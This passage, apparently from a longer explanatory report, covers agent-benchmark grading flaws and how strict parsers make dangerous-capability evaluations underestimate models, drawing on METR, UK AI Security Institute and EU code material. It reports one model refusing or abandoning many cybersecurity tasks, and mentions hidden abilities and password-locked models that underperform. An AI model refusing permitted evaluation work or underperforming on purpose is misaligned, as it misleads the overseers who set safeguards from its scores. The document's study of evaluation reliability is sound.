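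Zanoli and colleagues call the 156 equivalent results "false positives", meaning that the script reported errors where there were none. Readers who think of a pass as the positive result would call them false negatives.

One such column was described only as the growth rate of a country's gross national product. For Aruba, the agent wrote 0.0441, while the stored answer was 4.41, the same rate expressed as a percentage. All 178 values in the column differed by a factor of exactly 100, so the script found no matches.

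Some of the 156 cases aren't purely about format, such as stored answers with accidental duplicate rows, and columns where the agent replaced missing values with zero because the description didn't specify how to handle them. The paper doesn't report how many columns belong to each type.

An ambiguous description is a different problem. The agent's result and the stored answer differ in content, so changing how the script compares numbers could not fix it. One column was meant to hold the number of football matches each team won "in the 2010 season", but football seasons run across two calendar years. The agent counted the 2009/10 season, the stored answer fitted 2010/11, and only about 40% of the teams had the same number in both.

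Sometimes the stored answer itself is wrong. In one task, the agent had to mark posts by "the most influential user" in an online forum's database. The stored answer marked the posts of two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked about 306th, and left out users with scores above 87,000. Neither a clearer format nor a better agent would have helped, because nothing in the task indicated a score of 995.

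### Scores before and after correction

Zanoli and colleagues changed the script to accept equivalent true-or-false values, small rounding differences, percentages written as decimals, different representations of missing values, and any row order where the task didn't specify one. They also removed the 30 columns whose stored answers were wrong.

The researchers had considered correcting those columns instead, but they had no replacement answers they could trust. Three data engineers independently wrote SQL for all 30 columns, using only the task description and the source data, and each pair agreed on just 57.8% of the columns on average.

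The table shows how the same agent scored with each correction.

| Version of the benchmark | Tables accepted (of 203) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.66% |
| New script only | 61 | 30.05% |
| 30 columns removed only | 50 | 24.63% |
| Both corrections | 66 | 32.51% |

The new script alone accounts for 15 of the 20 additional tables. The corrections also removed the gap in score between the main harness and a simpler one using the same model. The simpler harness originally had 41 tables accepted, five fewer than the main one, but on the corrected benchmark both had 66, though not the same 66.

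Still, about two thirds of the tables failed after the corrections, and the newer model had raised the score much more than the corrections did. Most of the agent's remaining mistakes were in its SQL, such as joining two tables in a way that dropped valid rows.

To check the classification, three people reclassified a random sample of 50 columns and agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. To check the new script, three engineers judged whether pairs of columns were equivalent without knowing either script's result. They accepted all 20 sampled columns that only the new script had accepted, and all 15 that both scripts had accepted.

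Of 15 columns that both scripts had rejected, the engineers also judged 7 equivalent. The new script may still be too strict, or the engineers may have been more generous than the earlier classification, which attributed most rejections in this group to agent errors. Fifteen columns are too few to tell which.

### Finding unclear formats in transcripts

Audits like this take a lot of work for a single benchmark. The language models in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* instead search the transcripts of agents' runs, using this scale for answer formats:

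- 0: The task states the required format precisely.
- 1: The task states the format, but with minor ambiguities.
- 2: The format is unclear or missing.
- 3: The ambiguity caused a functionally correct answer to fail.

The final test of this scale covered 895 transcripts from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench (reproducing published research), KernelBench (writing fast code for graphics processors), τ²-bench (simulated customer service) and CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded all of them. Human reviewers then read 163 and gave 20 of those a grade of 2 or 3.

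That is 12%, but the reviewers deliberately picked many transcripts that the models had flagged. The paper's error rates correct for this and imply that roughly 6 to 10% of all 895 transcripts had a clear format problem. Fewer failed because of it, since a grade of 2 doesn't require a failure.

Some of the clearest cases came from CORE-Bench, whose tasks often did not say how many digits an answer should have. In one task the agent had to report the color of a line in a chart, and the grading script accepted "blue" but not "light blue" or the matching color code.

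In one CVE-Bench transcript, the agent recovered from an ambiguous format instruction. It had to send a file's contents in JSON, following a template with "file_path" as the field name. It first used "file_path" literally, then reread the instruction, resent the data with the file's actual path as the field name, and passed. With only one attempt, it would have failed despite having retrieved the right data. GPT-5.4 gave the transcript a 2, and the human reviewer gave it a 1.

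At least one of the two models flagged 16 of the 20 transcripts with clear problems, but together they also flagged 38 that the reviewers graded 0 or 1. After correction for the sampling, the pair caught an estimated 61% of the problems. This makes them useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but a benchmark with few flags could still have format problems. The real performance may be worse because the reviewers could see the models' output while grading, which may have influenced their grades.

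### Finding contradictions in the benchmark's files

Some format faults are visible before any agent runs. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave language models the four parts of each task: the instruction, a reference solution, the grading script and the setup of the computing environment. The models looked for contradictions between these parts and sorted them into 14 categories. One category covers reference solutions whose output breaks the format stated in the task.

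The main audit covered 102 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific data analysis, and 50 from BIXBench, which tests bioinformatics. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the agent had to save a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's structure as a line of text. But the grading script searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent would fail if it followed the instruction but could pass if it wrote names instead.

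This was one of 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Another task did not specify its output format at all. Two similar defects were a mix-up between a singular and a plural name and a wrong location for the output file. The remaining eight had other causes, such as a wrong input file or the wrong statistical measure.

Five models reported 383 findings in BIXBench, none in the category for reference solutions in the wrong format. Some reference solutions may still have had the wrong format, because the prompt told the models to attribute a problem to the instruction whenever it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution. The models also reported 36 cases where a grading script might not accept every valid form of answer. Several of these may be the same problem found by different models, and nobody has confirmed them all.

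The evidence for the method is stronger on BIXBench than on ScienceAgentBench. The 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench are real, but they all came from the audit itself, so they can't show how many defects the method misses. For BIXBench, experts had separately revised 17 of the 50 tasks, which gave the researchers 24 known problems to test the method against. The five models together identified 20 of them exactly, and the best single model identified 13. Another language model decided which findings matched, and the researchers checked the exact matches by hand. Auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

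Only one of the 24 known problems concerned the format of a number. The experts had added an instruction to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage. But the language model grading this task already accepted both, so the instruction may have been unnecessary. Whether a missing format instruction is a fault depends on how strict the grader is.

Hidden tests in programming benchmarks can also impose unstated requirements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions over details the task never mentioned, such as the name of a function.

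### How lenient a grader should be

Accepting more forms of answer can prevent these rejections, but every rule that does so can also let wrong answers through. A script that ignores row order cannot grade a task that asks for a ranking. A script that converts text to numbers will treat the product codes 007 and 7 as the same. A script that accepts several date styles needs a rule for whether 03/04/2026 is in March or April.

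The rule for percentages has the same weakness. A script that accepts any answer differing from the stored one by a factor of 100 will accept 4.41 for 0.0441, but also 441 for 4.41. The factor was the same in all 178 rows, but that would also happen if an agent mistakenly converted the whole column twice. The description has to specify which scale is right, and in the growth-rate example it didn't.

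Tu and colleagues found that BIXBench may grade one task too leniently. The task's grading script removes the minus sign when it converts answers to a standard form, so it may not distinguish an increase from a decrease. They list this as a strong possibility, not a confirmed defect.

Programming tests can be too lenient as well. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. Some tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers most often chose such lenient testing as the main problem.

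An audit that examines only failures will miss such cases. Zanoli and colleagues looked for faults only among rejected columns, so their corrections could raise the agent's score but were unlikely to lower it. The engineers also accepted the 15 columns that both scripts had accepted, which is some reassurance, but a sample of that size could easily miss a small share of wrong answers. When the creators of ScienceAgentBench repaired their benchmark, scores moved in both directions. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while one measure for a further-trained version fell from 43.1% to 41.2%.

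Zanoli and colleagues kept the 32 ambiguous columns because real requests are often unclear, and they think agents should be able to handle that. The goal is reasonable, but "the 2010 season" tests it poorly. A good data engineer would ask which season the customer meant. An agent that has only the written description must guess, and the script then checks whether it guessed the same season as the person who wrote the stored answer. A better test would let the agent ask, or give credit for any sensible reading that it states clearly.

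Forgiving the growth rates but not the football season seems a sensible way to separate format from content, even though both descriptions were incomplete. Someone who receives 0.0441 can turn it into 4.41 without going back to the data, but nobody can work out a team's wins in one season from its wins in another. The researchers acknowledge that other people might draw the line elsewhere.

Sometimes the format is part of the work. If another program will read the agent's table and accepts only dates like 2026-04-03, a table with dates in another style is unusable, however accurate it is. A strict grading script is appropriate in that case if the task states the requirement. If it doesn't, the agent can pass only by luck or by having seen the benchmark before.

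Evaluators can test a grading script before they use it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists graders that fail the benchmark's own reference solution among the common causes of misleading scores, and evaluators can easily check for this problem. A fuller test would give the script correct answers in several forms along with plausible wrong ones, such as a number with the wrong sign or a ranking in the wrong order. El Filali and Bedar also advise suspecting the task or the grader when an agent fails every one of many attempts at a task.

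When it is unclear how lenient to be, evaluators can publish both a strict and a lenient score for the same results, just as they can report a lowest and a highest score for runs with unreadable actions. In the ELT-Bench study, with the original stored answers, the strict script accepted 46 of the main agent's tables and the lenient one accepted 61.

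## Using a low score as evidence that a model cannot do something

Strict parsers and graders mostly make models look worse than they are. A company choosing a coding assistant may pass over a good one as a result, which is usually a small loss. The mistake matters more in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, because a low score there is reassuring. A developer may release a model with weaker safeguards because the model failed the test. If it failed only because the parser rejected its tool calls, an attacker could write a more tolerant parser and use the ability the test missed.

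Suppose an evaluator thinks beforehand that a model is equally likely to be able or unable to carry out a certain attack. An unable model always fails the test. In a harness that suits the model, an able one fails only 5% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model is able is

0.05 / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the harness cannot read any of this model's tool calls. An able model then fails with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62, so after the same reported score of zero, the probability that the model is able is 0.62 / 1.62, or about 38%.

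### Measured and attainable performance

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out what a model can do. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at the level the evaluation calls for. That level need not be the model's maximum. The gap that worries safety evaluators is

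elicitation gap = performance attainable with a given effort − measured performance

Nobody can directly observe a model's best possible performance. Evaluators can only report the best result they have found so far, and someone else may find a better one. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. The gap between reported and best possible performance can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

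The British institute also points out that malicious users differ in their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Writing a more tolerant parser takes only ordinary programming skill and no knowledge of the attack, so almost any attacker who can set up an agent could do it. A demonstration of a successful attack is harder to get, because someone has to know how to carry one out. Safety evaluators therefore have a reason to test demonstrations that show only the format separately from those that show a solved task, since results from the second kind apply only to attackers who could obtain such an example.

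### How METR treats format errors

In 2024, METR, a research organization that tests how well AI models can act on their own, published example guidelines for elicitation. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator doing all of that work. Evaluators first train the model at least briefly in following instructions and using tools, and give it the best harness available. They then sort the remaining failures.

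| Type of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to underlying ability, with an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks | "Failure to follow simple formatting correctly" | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to improve the model on development tasks |
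| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may harm others | A browsing tool that misreads some websites | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on development tasks and leave what remains |

METR gives three signs that a model's bad habit is spurious: an attentive non-expert can spot and correct it, GPT-4 can learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs in the same direction.

The agent in LifelongAgentBench that wrote a correct INSERT statement but left out the code block would pass the first of these tests, because anyone could fix its answer by adding three backticks. GPT-4's reply in AgentBench would fail, because it had placeholders instead of table and column names, and the person correcting it would have to write the SQL. METR's wording also covers only "simple" formatting, so it is less clear how to classify a model that fails to fill in a schema with dozens of nested fields.

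Counting each format failure as a success gives an upper limit on the score, which is the relevant figure for showing that a model is not dangerous. Fixing the malformed action and letting the run continue takes more work but gives a better estimate.

This leaves evaluators a lot of discretion, and METR proposes several checks. Excluding or repeating runs should never lower the total score. An outside reviewer should be able to read an explanation of each failure. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. Evaluators can test the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password.

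METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses." At the time, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are distinct. According to METR's *Autonomy evals guide*, evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat its failures as spurious, and underestimate it if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure.

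Format requirements can cause the second error. When GPT-4o-mini had to fill in Fan's long JSON schema, its answers were readable but more often wrong. Someone reading them would see bad mathematics and probably classify it as a real failure. They would have to test the model in another format to find out that it could do better.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found in its transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's protocol calls for researchers to run a pilot study first and to detect and fix "egregious failures". *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives examples of such failures. The institute had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, then examined the 6,390 transcripts. The agents had five tools, including a Linux shell and one for submitting answers. If a reply contained no tool call, the harness inserted a message telling the model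 to continue.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that three of the models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and two agents did so in fewer than 50%. The researchers found a negligible number of tool-call parsing errors in the log, so the parse rate would have looked almost perfect even for models that often failed to call a tool. A missing call did not end the run, but it used up part of the token budget and added reminders to the context.

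Many of these messages declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, so the models had often given up rather than made a formatting mistake. The institute thinks different prompts might have raised the tool-call rates but does not know whether the models would then have solved more tasks. A log of parsing errors can also miss calls that the server never recognized, as in Wang and Sang's experiment, so evaluators should search the raw text of replies with no recorded call.

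Another model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually submitted the refusal as its answer, using the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These tool calls were also readable. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted. It recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks with their scores.

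### What the EU code requires

The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty but doesn't define what evaluation means technically. They quote the Act's requirement for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which leaves developers to decide details such as how a parser should treat a missing bracket.

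The part of the code that covers the most capable models, which is available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize the risk of underestimating a model. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, and they must also match the model's expected use, for example by testing it with an equivalent harness and tools.

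The code requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These passages do not mention output formats, but a parser that rejects correct calls is plainly a software bug. If the model ignores a clear format instruction, that is not a software bug, but the general duty to avoid underestimating the model would still apply.

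A low score can also reduce a developer's obligations. Under the code, a developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks. A more capable model could meet this condition because it handled the benchmarks' answer format badly. The other conditions make this less likely to go unnoticed, since the developer must not know of any difference in ability that would materially increase the risk, and must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors.

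Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight developers have reported. It lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests as one of the measures. A larger token budget can help an agent recover from an occasional unreadable call, but not if the parser rejects every call.

### Whether following a format is part of the ability

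One argument for counting format failures against a model is that they also matter when companies use agents. A payment system, for example, cannot act on a request it cannot read, even if the request is sensible. El Filali and Bedar accordingly treat the prompt format as part of what an agent evaluation measures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that agents that fixed a tool-call or instruction-following error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and more capable agents may simply be better at both fixing errors and completing tasks.

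A format error can also reflect a real limitation in the model. If an agent formats its calls correctly for 100 turns and then starts making format errors, it may have lost track of its instructions, and METR counts difficulty in using earlier context as a real limitation. An evaluator who repairs every bad call would hide that difficulty.

On the other hand, evaluators usually choose the format arbitrarily. When Wang and Sang replaced the template and parser for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its score on simple function calls rose from zero to nearly perfect, so the model could presumably already call functions before the change. A person who wants to misuse a model can use whatever format works best. Developers also train models for particular harnesses, which Kirgis and colleagues list as one reason models may do worse in open-source harnesses.

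Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions: how well this model performs in this harness, and what it could do if someone made a modest effort to help it. Kirgis and colleagues make the same distinction about a token limit that stops an agent early. The limit makes the measurement wrong if the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks. If the benchmark is meant to measure one combination of model, harness and budget, the measurement is right but may not carry over to other settings. The same distinction applies to a strict parser. The EU code effectively requires developers to answer both questions, since they have to match both the expected use and the abilities of attackers.

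Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if its model can solve 30% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. In the original harness, the model solves 12 tasks, and another 40 runs end at a tool call that the parser cannot read. If all 40 had succeeded, the score would have been 52%, so the test can't show that the model is below the threshold. The evaluators then let the parser accept text around a call, allow one retry per turn and run the test again. This time the model solves 33 tasks, so the developer should add the safeguards. A customer who will use the original harness unchanged should still expect about 12%. If only 10 of the original runs had ended at an unreadable call, the upper limit would have been 22%, so fixing those calls could not have raised the score to 30%.

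People can still disagree about how much effort is modest. METR's guide aims for a procedure that a small, experienced team can complete within a month. Fine-tuning fits into that time, but it requires the ability to change the weights. For a model available only through a company's servers, the reason for including fine-tuning is that someone might steal the model or insiders might misuse it, and METR mentions both risks.

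### What a report should state

Readers can answer both questions only if the evaluators publish more than one score. The table shows what a report on the invented hacking test might contain.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | One, written by the evaluators, in which an agent reads a harmless text file |
| Parser rule | Strict: one JSON call and no other text. Lenient: one JSON call anywhere in the reply |
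| Retries and repairs | Strict: none. Lenient: one retry per turn after an error message, used 64 times; no changes to the content of a call |
| Parse rate | Strict: 97% of replies, with 40 runs ended by an unreadable call. Lenient: 99.8% of replies, with 2 runs ended this way |
| Tasks solved | Strict: 12%. Lenient: 33% |
| Second format | Commands between XML tags, with equally lenient rules: 35% |

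Readers can calculate the upper limit from the number of runs that ended early, but not from the parse rate alone. The British institute's transcripts show why the report should also give the share of replies that contained no call.

Evaluators should settle the lenient rules and the second format before the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends trying out prompts and settings on a separate set of tasks, typically 70 to 80% of the total, without looking at the rest. It calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The Network formally excludes agent evaluations from its guide but notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

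METR, by contrast, allows evaluators to fix spurious failures that first appear in the final test. The two recommendations are compatible if the late fix is a general rule, such as accepting output without a code block, and the evaluators apply it to every run. They should publish the scores from before and after the fix, along with the reason for it.

The network also advises recording the model version, the host and all prompt templates, and checking early results against the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy can reveal an unsuitable chat template before the evaluators run the full test.

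The second format helps readers judge how far to trust the lenient score. In the example, 33% and 35% are close, so the choice between JSON and XML probably made little difference. If the model had solved 60% with XML tags, the evaluators could not have treated 33% as close to its limit.
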